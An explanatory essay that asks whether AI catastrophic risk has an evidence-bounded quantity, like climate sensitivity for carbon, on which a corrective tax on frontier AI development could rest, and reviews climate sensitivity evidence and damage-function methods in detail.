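# Whether AI risk has an equivalent of climate sensitivity on which a damage price could rest

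## How a damage price is built and what could anchor it

A damage price is a charge on an activity, set to match the harm that one more unit of the activity does to people who have no part in it. Under a carbon tax, for example, a power station pays for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, at a rate that economists derive from estimates of what climate change will cost. Researchers have proposed similar charges for developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, to cover the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Setting such a charge requires a numerical estimate of the risk. Part of the estimate behind a carbon tax comes from physics, and it is an open question whether AI risk has anything comparable.

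### External costs and corrective prices

A factory pays for its coal and labour but not for the harm its smoke does to the neighbours. Economists call this unpaid harm an external cost, or an externality. Arthur Pigou used industrial smoke as an example in 1920 and argued that a tax could add the external cost to the price. Such a tax is now called a Pigouvian tax. Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the rate should approximate the marginal external cost, which is the harm from one more unit of the taxed activity.

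A corrective price should equal the marginal harm, which is the harm that one more unit of output does to outsiders. Suppose that harm is $80. With a charge of $80, a firm that would gain $50 from the unit gives it up, and a firm that would gain $100 produces it and pays. Both decisions are right for society. At $20, the first firm would produce the unit even though the harm exceeds its gain, and at $200 the second firm would give up the unit even though its gain exceeds the harm. A corrective price therefore has to be roughly the right size, because a tax on a harmful activity can itself do damage if it is too high.

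In one table, Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk from frontier development among the costs that AI companies do not pay, and describe the probability and expected harm of such events as "inherently speculative". A company does have some reason to avoid a catastrophe, since it would be harmed too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among several laboratories in which a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each laboratory still considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The rest falls on its rivals and, outside the model, on the public.

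### From a tonne of carbon to a sum of money

The social cost of carbon is the present money value of all future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The extra tonne raises the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which traps more heat and warms the surface. A damage function, a formula that converts warming into a loss of income, life or welfare, then gives the harm in each future year. Economists discount each year's harm according to how far off it is and add the results to get a single value for today. In *How Do We Price an Unknowable Risk?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, R. David Simpson shows that $100 due in a century is worth $8.46 now at a discount rate of 2.5 percent a year, and about 76 cents at 5 percent.

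Economists simulate the chain twice, first with an expected path of emissions and then with a pulse of extra carbon dioxide added to it. The price is the difference in discounted damage between the two runs, per tonne of carbon dioxide added. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, did this for a pulse in 2020, drawing values for the uncertain inputs 10,000 times. Their mean price was $185 a tonne, with a 5 to 95 percent range of $44 to $413.

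Equilibrium climate sensitivity belongs to the link between concentration and warming. It is the long-run rise in average global surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Warming grows roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, so each doubling adds about the same number of degrees:

long-run warming ≈ S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here S is the climate sensitivity, C₀ the starting concentration and C the new one. If S were 3 degrees, a 50% rise in concentration would eventually cause about 1.75 degrees of warming, since log₂ 1.5 is about 0.585.

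This link affects the price considerably. When Simpson wrote in 2022, the US government's figure was $51 a tonne, assuming a central projection of warming and a 3 percent discount rate. With the same discount rate and a more extreme rise in temperature, the figure was $152.

For any one future year, the chain is a product:

harm per extra tonne = (extra concentration per extra tonne) × (extra warming per unit of extra concentration) × (extra damage per extra degree)

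The damage price is the sum of each year's damage after discounting. Each year's damage is a product of factors, and each factor is the change in one quantity per unit change in another.

### The simplest AI price

The AI calculation is much shorter:

expected loss = probability of catastrophe × loss if it happens

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses standard figures from American regulation to estimate what avoiding the risk is worth. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than the US average GDP per person of about $85,000. This calculation does not depend on the welfare of future generations.

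Agencies routinely use the $10 million figure, but the 1 percent has much less support. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were several times higher, then adopts 1 percent over the next two decades as a reasonable benchmark. In an account of the work from his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), he says "We don't quite know what the risk is" and adds that a risk above zero is enough to justify action. *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier's (2025) discussion of Jones's paper, finds the main conclusion incontrovertible given experts' forecasts of extinction-level risk, so that assessment depends heavily on the forecasts. Jones and Chevalier both start from an elicited probability, which comes from asking people for their judgement and not from data or a tested theory.

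Jones wants to set a budget for safety work rather than a tax, so he also needs to know how much the spending would reduce the risk. His rough estimate multiplies three terms: the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, the 1 percent risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. He thinks it plausible that 1 percent more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its current level, an elasticity of 0.01. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8 percent, so spending at least roughly that share of GDP could be worthwhile.

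There is even less evidence for the elasticity than for the 1 percent. In Jones's simulations, the share of the risk that spending could ever remove ranges from 0 to 1, which covers every possible value.

### A level and a response coefficient

A response coefficient is how much an outcome changes for each added unit of the activity being priced. Climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, is one link in such a coefficient. A probability of AI catastrophe is a level of risk, not a measure of how much each unit of activity adds to it. Its climate counterpart would be a forecast such as "a 30 percent chance that the world is more than 3 degrees warmer by 2100". That forecast depends on atmospheric physics, population growth, solar panel prices and election results together, so somebody could have excellent grounds for it without knowing the effect of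 one more tonne of emissions.

To see why this matters for a price, imagine two worlds in which everyone agrees that the probability of AI catastrophe is 10 percent. In one of them the danger comes entirely from knowledge that is already public, and another large training run changes nothing. In the other, a hundred large runs are on the way and each adds a tenth of a percentage point. The level is the same in both. The correct charge on a training run is zero in one world and very large in the other. The formula for a corrective price is therefore

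price per unit = loss to others × change in probability per extra unit

and the level does not appear in it. Dividing the level by the total amount of activity is a tempting shortcut, but it gives an average. The average equals the marginal figure only if the risk climbs in a straight line from zero, which nobody has shown.

The formula also needs a unit. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is the obvious candidate because it can be counted. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper mainly about efficiency and sustainability, mentions a tax on the number of arithmetic operations each company uses. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) designs a fee for catastrophe risk. Developers above a size threshold would pay into a government indemnity programme for each training run, and the fee would rise or fall with the run's compute. The risk estimates would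 come from a regular survey of experts, including developers. In Trout's sample question, respondents estimate how likely a particular disaster is within a set period if a developer trains an AI with an amount of compute x.

Asking that question at several values of x gives a curve whose slope is a response coefficient. This is the right kind of number for a price, but it is as much a matter of opinion as the 1 percent. Trout would pay respondents through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scheme that rewards answers that turn out more common than respondents predicted. The scheme gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it cannot make those beliefs accurate.

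Compute is also difficult to use as a unit because the risk from an hour on an AI chip depends on what the chip is used for, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. In Gan's model, a laboratory splits its compute among serving customers, research that makes AI models more capable and research that makes them safer, and the safety research lowers the danger of every later model. A flat tax on compute would charge all three uses at the same rate.

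Gan's own answer is to estimate how much slowing down would reduce the risk. His model uses a hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up, so 1 percent a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Some hazard comes from each month that an AI model of a given capability is in use, and some from each unit of capability gained. From these Gan derives the "value of a month", the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. It is 0.083 in his main scenario, where half of all compute goes to capability research. The first month of delay would therefore lower a 75 percent risk to about 73 percent.

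That is a response coefficient for speed. But the 75 percent comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offers the figure as an example, along with a guess that strict regulation could lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause reproduces the 40 percent, and he says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. So the coefficient is largely the gap between two levels of risk set by judgment. Its sign also depends on assumptions. If all the danger comes from having models in use, at a constant rate, then going slower only lengthens the exposure, and a month of delay has negative value.

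The release of a model is another possible unit. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) calls for forecasts of the probability of disaster if a company deploys a particular model. In one example, a hypothetical future model is released without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and the forecast is the probability that an incident kills at least a million people by a fixed date, with access to the model as a substantial cause. This is much more specific than a general probability of doom, but it is still a level of risk, and Abaluck concedes that it would be more useful for decisions to know how the probability changes under different rules.

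Risk managers call the difference that a release makes its marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines this as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, and finds that developers choose different baselines. The choice can determine how risky a release appears. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose trained parameters anyone can download, notes that a release adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere. The same release could look alarming if measured against a world without AI. The framework also reports that most evaluations do not systematically measure models against such baselines.

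### Four tests for an anchor

An anchor is a price input whose range is limited by evidence that people who disagree about the conclusion can check. The four tests below are used to judge whether an input meets this definition. They were devised for this comparison and do not come from a published standard.

1. The quantity has a definition apart from any one model.
2. Several independent lines of evidence bear on it.
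3. Evidence can rule values out.
4. The relation stays stable while the price is in force.

Any modeller can produce a precise coefficient, so the first test is whether someone using a different model could look for the same quantity. Degrees of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide means the same thing in every climate model, and it means something to a geologist who uses none. The scenario in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, has a "safety yield" of 0.086 a month, the amount of protective knowledge that a month of safety research adds. Someone with different equations would have no such number to compare with it. The underlying idea could apply in other models, but Gan writes that "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard."

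In the second test, lines of evidence are independent if a mistake in one does not carry over into another. Misreading a sediment core, for example, does not affect the thermometer record. Opinions are harder to keep independent. If a thousand respondents have read the same few essays, their answers may amount to one line of evidence, even if the statistical error on the average is small.

The third test is hard to apply to any probability of a single event. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction by 2040 at 1 percent and another puts it at 50 percent. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the first by a factor of only about two, because the first gave survival a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 50 percent. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Abaluck proposes having the same forecasters predict smaller and more frequent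 events, such as security incidents short of disaster, and checking those predictions. This can expose a bad forecaster, but separate evidence is needed to show that skill at predicting the small events carries over to the large one.

The last requirement is stability, because companies plan around a tax rate and a legislature or agency needs time to change it. Trout would keep the fee scale fixed between surveys, which might take place once a year. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the ordinary pace cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month race. If anything like that were true, a rate fixed for a year would be badly wrong for most of that year. The capability that a unit of compute provides can also change, because better algorithms get more out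 of the same number of operations. Trout tries to correct for this by charging for "effective compute", the raw operations multiplied by an efficiency factor, which a government agency would have to re-estimate as algorithms improve.

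## How climate sensitivity is bounded by physical evidence

The Earth absorbs sunlight and gives off infrared radiation to space, and its average temperature holds steady when the two flows match. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the outgoing radiation, so when its concentration rises, the planet gains more energy than it loses. The surface then warms until the two flows match again. Climate sensitivity is the total warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. It depends on the size of the initial imbalance, which climate scientists call the forcing, and on how much extra energy escapes for each degree of warming.

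### The energy balance

In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) estimate that doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Most of this, 2.9 watts, is infrared radiation that the added carbon dioxide absorbs directly, and detailed radiation calculations closely agree on this figure. The upper atmosphere cools within a few months and sends less energy to space, which adds another 0.9. Quick changes in clouds, water vapour and the land surface supply the remaining 0.2.

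The energy that escapes per degree is harder to pin down, because warming changes several things at once. A warmer planet radiates more, but warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Snow and ice melt and expose darker surfaces, and clouds change too. These responses are feedbacks, and their effects on the energy balance add up:

| Response to one degree of warming | Extra energy lost, watts per square metre | Standard deviation |
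|---|---|---|
| Warmer surface and air radiate more | +3.20 | 0.10 |
| Water vapour and the temperature profile of the air | −1.15 | 0.15 |
| Less snow and ice | −0.30 | 0.15 |
| Clouds | −0.45 | 0.33 |
| Upper atmosphere and air chemistry | 0 | 0.18 |
| Net | +1.30 | 0.44 |

The net figure is the strength of the stabilising feedback, and dividing the forcing by it gives the sensitivity:

sensitivity = 4.0 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1 °C

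The first row of the table is close to textbook physics. A standard radiation formula gives about 3.3, and climate models give 3.2. Clouds account for more than half of the variance in the net feedback. Moving the net feedback by one standard deviation in either direction gives sensitivities of about 2.3 and 4.7 °C. These are 0.8 degrees below and 1.6 degrees above the central estimate, even though the error in the feedback is symmetric.

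### Why the upper tail is long

Writing the feedbacks as a chain of repeated warming shows where this lopsidedness comes from. Without any feedbacks beyond the extra radiation, a doubling would warm the surface by about 1.2 °C. That warming adds water vapour and melts snow, which causes further warming equal to some fraction f of the first. The second round then causes a third, smaller by the same fraction, and so on:

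sensitivity = 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f)

In the table above, the amplifying feedbacks cancel 1.90 of the 3.20 watts, so f is about 0.6 and the sensitivity is 3.0 °C. If f is really 0.5, the sensitivity is 2.4 °C, and if it is 0.7, the sensitivity is 4.0 °C, so an error of 0.1 in f can lower the result by 0.6 °C or raise it by 1.0 °C. At f = 0.8, the sensitivity is 6.0 °C. At f = 1, warming would continue without limit, which the long and fairly stable geological record excludes.

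In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) assumed that errors in f follow a bell curve and worked out the resulting distribution of sensitivity. With an average f of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of the climate models of the time, the median is 3.4 °C and the 95 percent range runs from about 2 °C to more than 12 °C. The same formula fitted most of the distributions that other groups had published using very different methods. Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the individual feedbacks would do little to narrow the range, and suggested this was why three decades of research had not narrowed it.

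That conclusion was too gloomy. In a reply, Hannart (2009) accepted the framework but argued that a smaller spread in the feedbacks narrows the range of sensitivity almost proportionally. Both sides are partly right, as the formula shows. If the average f stays at 0.65 and its standard deviation halves from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C, the band Roe and Baker emphasised, stays at 18 percent, because the band gains as much probability from above as it loses to lower values. But the central 68 percent of the distribution shrinks from 2.2–8.0 °C to 2.7–4.8 °C, and the chance of anything above 8 °C, including runaway cases, drops from 16 percent to 2. This drop matters a great deal for setting a carbon price, because the worst damage would occur at those high sensitivities.

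The formula also describes only what follows from knowledge of feedbacks. Other evidence bears on the sensitivity directly and can cut the tail off.

### Three lines of evidence

Sherwood's team of 25 scientists combined three bodies of evidence: studies of feedbacks in today's climate, the warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. They used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. It starts from a prior, the probability given to each possible value before looking at the evidence. It then multiplies by the likelihood, which is how probable the observed evidence would be if that value were true:

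probability of a value ∝ prior × likelihood of feedback evidence × likelihood of historical evidence × likelihood of past-climate evidence

A value for climate sensitivity is plausible only if it fits every line of evidence reasonably well. The lines of evidence don't need to give the same range. If one showed that the sensitivity was above 3 °C and another that it was between 0 and 4 °C, the sensitivity would be between 3 and 4 °C.

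The first evidence comes from climate feedbacks. Low clouds over tropical oceans reflect sunlight, so losing them adds to the warming. Satellite observations put this effect at 0.3 to 1.7 watts per square metre per degree, over the quarter of the globe where it operates. Simulations fine enough to reproduce the air motions inside clouds give a similar range. With no cloud feedback at all and every other feedback at its central value, the sensitivity is 2.3 °C. For the sensitivity to be as low as 1.5 °C, clouds would have to oppose warming by about 0.9 watts per square metre per degree, but the best estimate is that they amplify it by 0.45.

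In 2001 Richard Lindzen and colleagues proposed a well-known hypothesis for a strong cooling effect of this kind. They suggested that the high clouds over warm tropical seas shrink as the surface warms and let more heat escape, like the iris of an eye opening. Researchers could check this against satellite measurements of radiation. Sherwood and colleagues accepted that a modest effect in the proposed direction was likely, but estimated it at about a tenth of the original size.

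The historical record also tells against low values. When the assessment came out in 2020, the world had warmed by around 1 °C and carbon dioxide had risen from 280 to about 416 parts per million, well short of a doubling. High values are much harder to exclude this way, because the energy balance for a planet still warming has an extra term:

sensitivity = 4 × warming so far ÷ (forcing so far − energy imbalance that remains)

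With 1 °C of warming, a net figure of 2 watts per square metre gives a sensitivity of 2 °C, and a net figure of 1 watt gives 4 °C. The uncertainty over aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, is about 1 watt. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, cite estimates of aerosols' present cooling effect ranging from 0.6 to 1.6 watts per square metre. A very sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling could have produced much the same temperature record as a less sensitive one with weak cooling.

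Recent decades may also be a poor guide to later ones. Between 1980 and 2015, the western tropical Pacific warmed markedly while the eastern part hardly warmed at all. That pattern favours low cloud in the east, so clouds limited warming more than scientists expect them to in the long run.

The strongest evidence against high values comes from the last ice age. About 20,000 years ago, the world was roughly 3 to 7 °C colder, with less greenhouse gas in the air, large bright ice sheets and more dust. Researchers can estimate how much energy each of these changes removed. If sensitivity were very high, that loss would have cooled the world more than the geological traces indicate. According to Carbon Brief's *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (2020), an article by members of the team, the true value could exceed 4.5 °C only if scientists had severely overestimated the changes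 in ice sheets and dust, clouds amplified warming much more than satellite data suggest, and future feedbacks were much stronger than those of the historical period.

A climate sensitivity below 1.5 °C is just as hard to defend. It would require an undiscovered cloud process with a strong cooling effect, aerosols that have barely cooled the planet, and an error in the estimated warmth of the mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago.

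The team combined the three lines of evidence and got a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 5 to 95 percent range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. These ranges are for the warming extrapolated from the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide, which differs slightly from equilibrium sensitivity. In long model runs, the full equilibrium warming averages about 6 percent more. The team put the chance that equilibrium sensitivity is below 2 °C at less than 5 percent, and the chance that it is above 4.5 °C at 6 to 18 percent. The lower limit is therefore firmer than the upper one, as expected from the gain formula.

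### What forty years of research changed

The first well-known range of estimates for climate sensitivity came from a 1979 report led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. It was based largely on two early climate models, one of which projected 2 °C of warming when carbon dioxide doubled and the other 4 °C. Charney's group widened this range by half a degree at each end, to between 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C.

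| Assessment | Range, °C | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 2007 | 2.0–4.5 | at least 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | at least 66% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.3–4.7 | 90% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.0–5.0 | 90% |

The IPCC's 2021 range is exactly as wide as Charney's, but Charney attached no probability to his. The 2013 report put the chance that the true value lay outside its range at up to one in three, and the 2021 report put it at about one in ten. The evidence has also expanded from a pair of models to several kinds of sources that can be checked against each other.

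In 2013, estimates of climate sensitivity from the historical record were around 2 °C, while models and studies of feedbacks gave higher values. The IPCC lowered the bottom of its range in response to this disagreement. Much of the later research tried to explain the mismatch, and found that the unusual pattern of Pacific warming was part of the cause.

### A dispute over 4.8 degrees

Researchers are still testing the upper end of the sensitivity range. In *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide* (2013), Hansen, Sato and colleagues used the warming since the last ice age to derive a sensitivity of 3 ± 1 °C. They called the error "partly subjective" because the ice-age temperature was poorly known. Newer reconstructions put that temperature lower. A larger temperature change from the same forcing implies a higher sensitivity, and in 2023 Hansen and a larger group estimated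 about 4.8 °C. New work on the Pliocene raised the estimated warmth of that period from about 3 °C above pre-industrial levels to about 4 °C, and also implied a sensitivity of 4.8 °C.

In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (January 2026), Cooper, Armour and colleagues accepted the higher temperatures but disputed the inference. Besides a different carbon dioxide level, the Pliocene had less ice on Greenland and West Antarctica, forests further north, and different coastlines and mountains. According to the paper, these differences concentrated the warming in the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic. Warming there, relative to the tropics, makes the air less stable and thins the low clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight. A doubling of carbon dioxide today, with the ice sheets in place, would not produce the same pattern of warming.

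To measure the effect, Cooper's group fed maps of sea temperature and sea ice into five models of the atmosphere. One map showed the pre-industrial climate, another the warming expected from doubled carbon dioxide, and several others showed possible versions of the Pliocene. Everything else stayed at modern settings, so any change in the energy balance came from the temperatures and their pattern. In all five models the Pliocene pattern weakened the stabilising feedback, by an average of 0.37 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

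The group estimates a total Pliocene forcing of 3.9 watts per square metre, with 2.2 from greenhouse gases and 1.7 from changes in ice, vegetation and land. Dividing this by 4.1 °C of warming gives a stabilising feedback of about 0.95 watts per square metre per °C. Applied directly to a modern doubling of CO2, which adds 4 watts per square metre, that feedback implies 4.2 °C of warming. Adding back the 0.37 raises the feedback to 1.32 and lowers the sensitivity to 3.0 °C. In the full calculation, which also allows for slow feedbacks, the most likely value falls from 3.7 to 2.7 °C.

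A corrected feedback of 1.32 is nearly the same as the 1.30 that Sherwood and colleagues obtained by adding up present-day feedbacks. The match is partly luck, given the error bars on both numbers, but it is the agreement one would hope for if both methods were measuring the same thing.

After making a similar correction for the ice age and including the older evidence, Cooper and colleagues estimate a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 66 percent range of 2.4 to 3.4 and a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 4.0. This would make 4.8 °C very unlikely. But it is too early to consider the question settled. Traces of past temperature are sparse in the Southern Ocean, where much of the correction arises, and the Pliocene forcing has a standard deviation of 1.2 watts. Hansen's group still argues for high values. Boardman and colleagues describe a 2025 paper in which the group infers 4.5 °C from changes in how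 much sunlight the Earth reflects. Such strong amplification would also count against low values. Boardman and colleagues also cite a recent estimate from the historical record of about 2.2 °C, with a 90 percent range of 1.6 to 3.0.

The record heat of 2023 and 2024 provided another test. Boardman's group compared 31 climate models with observed warming since 1975 to estimate the transient response. This is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles, if it rises by 1 percent a year. It is smaller than the equilibrium figure because the deep ocean is still warming at that point. Models that simulate faster past warming also have a larger transient response, so the group could use the observed trend to estimate the real value. Their estimate is 1.81 °C, with a 90 percent range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. Adding the years from 2020 to 2024 raised it only slightly, and the most sensitive models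 still warm faster than the real world has. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, June 2026) also indicates moderate sensitivity, based on observations of ice in clouds.

### Where judgement remains

All of this involves some opinion, most clearly in the choice of prior. For ordinary measurements, the evidence usually outweighs the prior, but Sherwood and colleagues say that evidence on climate sensitivity is not yet strong enough for that. In their main calculation, they treat all strengths of each feedback as equally likely beforehand. An alternative is to treat all sensitivities up to 20 °C as equally likely, which sounds just as neutral but gives far more weight to high values. Switching to it moves Cooper's 90 percent range from 2.1–4.0 °C to 2.3–4.6 °C.

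The prior matters much more when there is little evidence. With the alternative prior and the Pliocene as the only evidence, Cooper's 90 percent range is 1.9 to 12.9 °C. Adding the other lines of evidence lowers the top of the range to 4.6 °C.

That only works if the lines are independent. Sherwood's team give the example of two readings from different kinds of thermometer, each with an error of 2 °C, which together have an error of 1.4 °C. Reading the same thermometer twice does not reduce the error. Two thermometers from one manufacturer fall somewhere in between, and so do the lines of climate evidence, because researchers use climate models to interpret all of them. A shared mistake about clouds, for instance, could affect both the feedback estimates and Cooper's corrections. Cooke and Wielicki (2018), in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*,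 warn that rules of thumb for combining such evidence easily mislead.

Experts also adjust uncertainty estimates using their own judgment. The published uncertainty for tropical low clouds was 0.11 watts per square metre per degree, and Sherwood's team raised it to 0.16 because they doubted that today's observations fully apply to a warmer climate. Another team might have chosen 0.14 or 0.20.

A sceptic can test these judgements by changing them and recalculating. Sherwood's team did this by trying the other prior and leaving out whole lines of evidence. The 66 percent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C and the 90 percent range within 2.0 to 5.7 °C. Cooper's group allowed for the overlap between their Pliocene and ice-age corrections and found that ignoring it changed the results by less than 0.1 °C. Opponents and supporters of carbon taxes can argue about the same sea-temperature maps, so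 a damage price can rest on climate sensitivity even though its upper limit is uncertain.

Climate sensitivity is fairly stable, but it can change because feedbacks vary with the state of the climate. Cooper's projections assume that the great ice sheets survive this century. Losing the West Antarctic sheet could set off some of the same amplification that occurred in the Pliocene.

### From a distribution to a carbon price

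Calculating a carbon price requires the whole distribution of climate sensitivity, not only its central value. Rennert and colleagues therefore varied sensitivity, along with other inputs, across 10,000 draws and averaged the results to get their central price.

High values of climate sensitivity raise the expected harm per tonne by more than their probability suggests. If damage grows with the square of warming, a common type of assumption in damage functions, then doubling the sensitivity doubles both the warming from an extra tonne and the harm from each bit of extra warming, so the harm per tonne quadruples. In a made-up example, sensitivity has a 25 percent chance of being 2 °C, a 50 percent chance of 3 °C, a 20 percent chance of 4.5 °C and a 5 percent chance of 8 °C. The average harm per tonne is then about 40 percent higher than if sensitivity were certain to be 3 °C, and the 5 percent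 chance of 8 °C accounts for a quarter of the total. People who agree on the best estimate will therefore still disagree about the price if they disagree about the upper tail.

Delay reduces this effect, because the full equilibrium warming can take more than a thousand years to arrive and discounting shrinks harm that comes late. Price models therefore need the year-by-year path of warming, which depends on how fast the ocean takes up heat as well as on the sensitivity. To estimate how their revised distribution of sensitivity affects that path, Cooper's group resampled a large set of runs from FaIR, a simple climate model that the IPCC used for its 2021 projections, to match the distribution. Under a middling emissions scenario, projected warming for the last two decades of this century was 2.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, with a 90 percent range of 1.9 to 3.2 °C. Without the correction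 for warming patterns, it was 2.7 °C, with a range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C. The correction matters less for 2100 than for equilibrium, partly because FaIR's runs already have to reproduce the warming observed so far.

Even so, the remaining uncertainty is expensive. Sherwood's team cite a 2015 estimate that halving the uncertainty in a measure of climate sensitivity would save $10 trillion on average, if governments made the best possible use of the information.

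## How warming becomes money, and where expert judgement enters

With a value for climate sensitivity, an economist can work out how far temperatures will eventually rise. The damage function then converts that rise into a cost, and the evidence for this step is much thinner. In 2025 the world was about 1.43 °C warmer than before industrialisation, according to a scientific review covered in Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* (2026). A carbon price must also include the harm from 3 or 4 °C of warming, which no modern economy has experienced.

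The assumed shape of the damage curve beyond the data can matter more than the data. Suppose 1 °C of warming costs 0.5 percent of world income. At 4 °C, the cost is 2 percent if damage grows in proportion to warming, 8 percent if it grows with the square of warming, and 32 percent if it grows with the cube, though all three curves fit the same observation at 1 °C.

Economists estimate damage functions in two main ways. They add up the harm sector by sector, or they measure how the whole economy has responded to past weather.

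### Adding up sectors

Rennert and colleagues, whose mean price was $185 a tonne, used the sector method. They ran the same extra tonne of carbon dioxide through separate models of farming, sea level, energy use in buildings, and deaths from heat and cold.

| Sector | Mean harm per tonne | 5 to 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $90 | $39 to $165 |
| Farming | $84 | −$23 to $263 |
| Energy for buildings | $9 | $4 to $15 |
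| Sea level | $2 | $0 to $4 |

Farming has the widest range, which includes a net benefit because warmth and extra carbon dioxide may help some crops. The figure for sea level looks small because the sea rises slowly, so most of the harm comes late and is reduced by discounting. The team also assumed that coastal regions foresee the rise and protect themselves in the best available way, so damage would be higher in towns that build their sea walls too late.

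The narrow ranges for energy and sea level also understate the uncertainty, because they cover uncertainty about the climate and the economy but not about the damage relationship. The underlying studies of deaths and farming gave error estimates for the damage itself, which the team sampled from, but it had no such estimates for energy and sea level.

To estimate damage at unobserved temperatures this way, a modeller must assume that people and crops will respond to heat much as they do in today's studies, or guess how they will adapt. The list of sectors must also be close to complete. Rennert's team left out lost labour productivity, conflict, migration and species loss, among other things, and expect including them to raise the price.

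### Reading damage from past weather

The alternative is to look at total output, which covers every sector at once. Some early studies compared hot places with cool ones at a single date. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) criticises this practice at length and quotes the economist Richard Tol's description of its key assumption, that the pattern seen across space also holds over time. This assumption is doubtful because regions have had centuries to adapt to their own climates, and because a hot region can trade with a cool one, which helps less when both are warming.

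More recent studies compare each place with itself, in hot years and cool ones. A simplified version of the equation is

growth this year = the place's usual growth + worldwide shocks + effect of this year's weather + everything else

The advantage is that weather varies almost at random with respect to the economy, since events such as bank failures don't cause hot summers. But *The economic impact of weather and climate* (2021) explains that this identifies the effect of weather, while climate is the distribution from which weather comes. People respond to a wet day with an umbrella and to a wetter climate with flood gates. Inferring the effect of climate from the effect of weather therefore requires extra assumptions, and adaptation could make the lasting cost of heat lower than the cost of a single hot year.

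An economist must also decide whether heat lowers income once or slows its growth. If warming takes 0.25 percent off world income once, the world will be 0.25 percent poorer in 75 years than it would have been, but if warming takes 0.25 percentage points off growth every year, it will be 17 percent poorer. It is hard to tell these cases apart with a few decades of data, because an economy may take years to recover from a shock. An article from AEI, a free-market think tank, cites an academic test of 800 plausible versions of the damage function, whose results ranged from large gains to large losses.

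### What moves the price most

Rennert's team started from DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, and replaced its parts step by step. DICE gave a price of $44 a tonne. New climate and population modules, with a discount rate of 3 percent, raised it to $59, and the sector-by-sector damages raised it to $80. Lowering the discount rate to 2 percent raised it to $185, and this last step accounted for 74 percent of the total increase. At 1.5 percent the price would be $308.

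Replacing the sector damages with either of two functions drawn from reviews of the wider literature changed the mean by −18 to +11 percent. This is a useful check on the central figure, though not a fully independent one, because economists working on damages draw on a shared set of studies.

This calculation relies on expert opinion well before it reaches the damage function. The team used one formal survey of experts to adjust its projections of economic growth and another to project emissions to 2300. Its 2 percent discount rate reflects observed interest rates, but the team also cites the rate's agreement with a survey of academic economists.

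Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, looked across the whole field. They collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The mean for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $132 and the median only $39, because a small number of very high estimates pull the mean up. They then calculated how much of the variation each modelling choice accounts for:

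| Modelling choice | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Which model, and allowance for model error | 24% |
| Lasting damage to economic growth | 13% |
| Earth system, including climate sensitivity | 7% |
| Parameters of the damage function | 6% |
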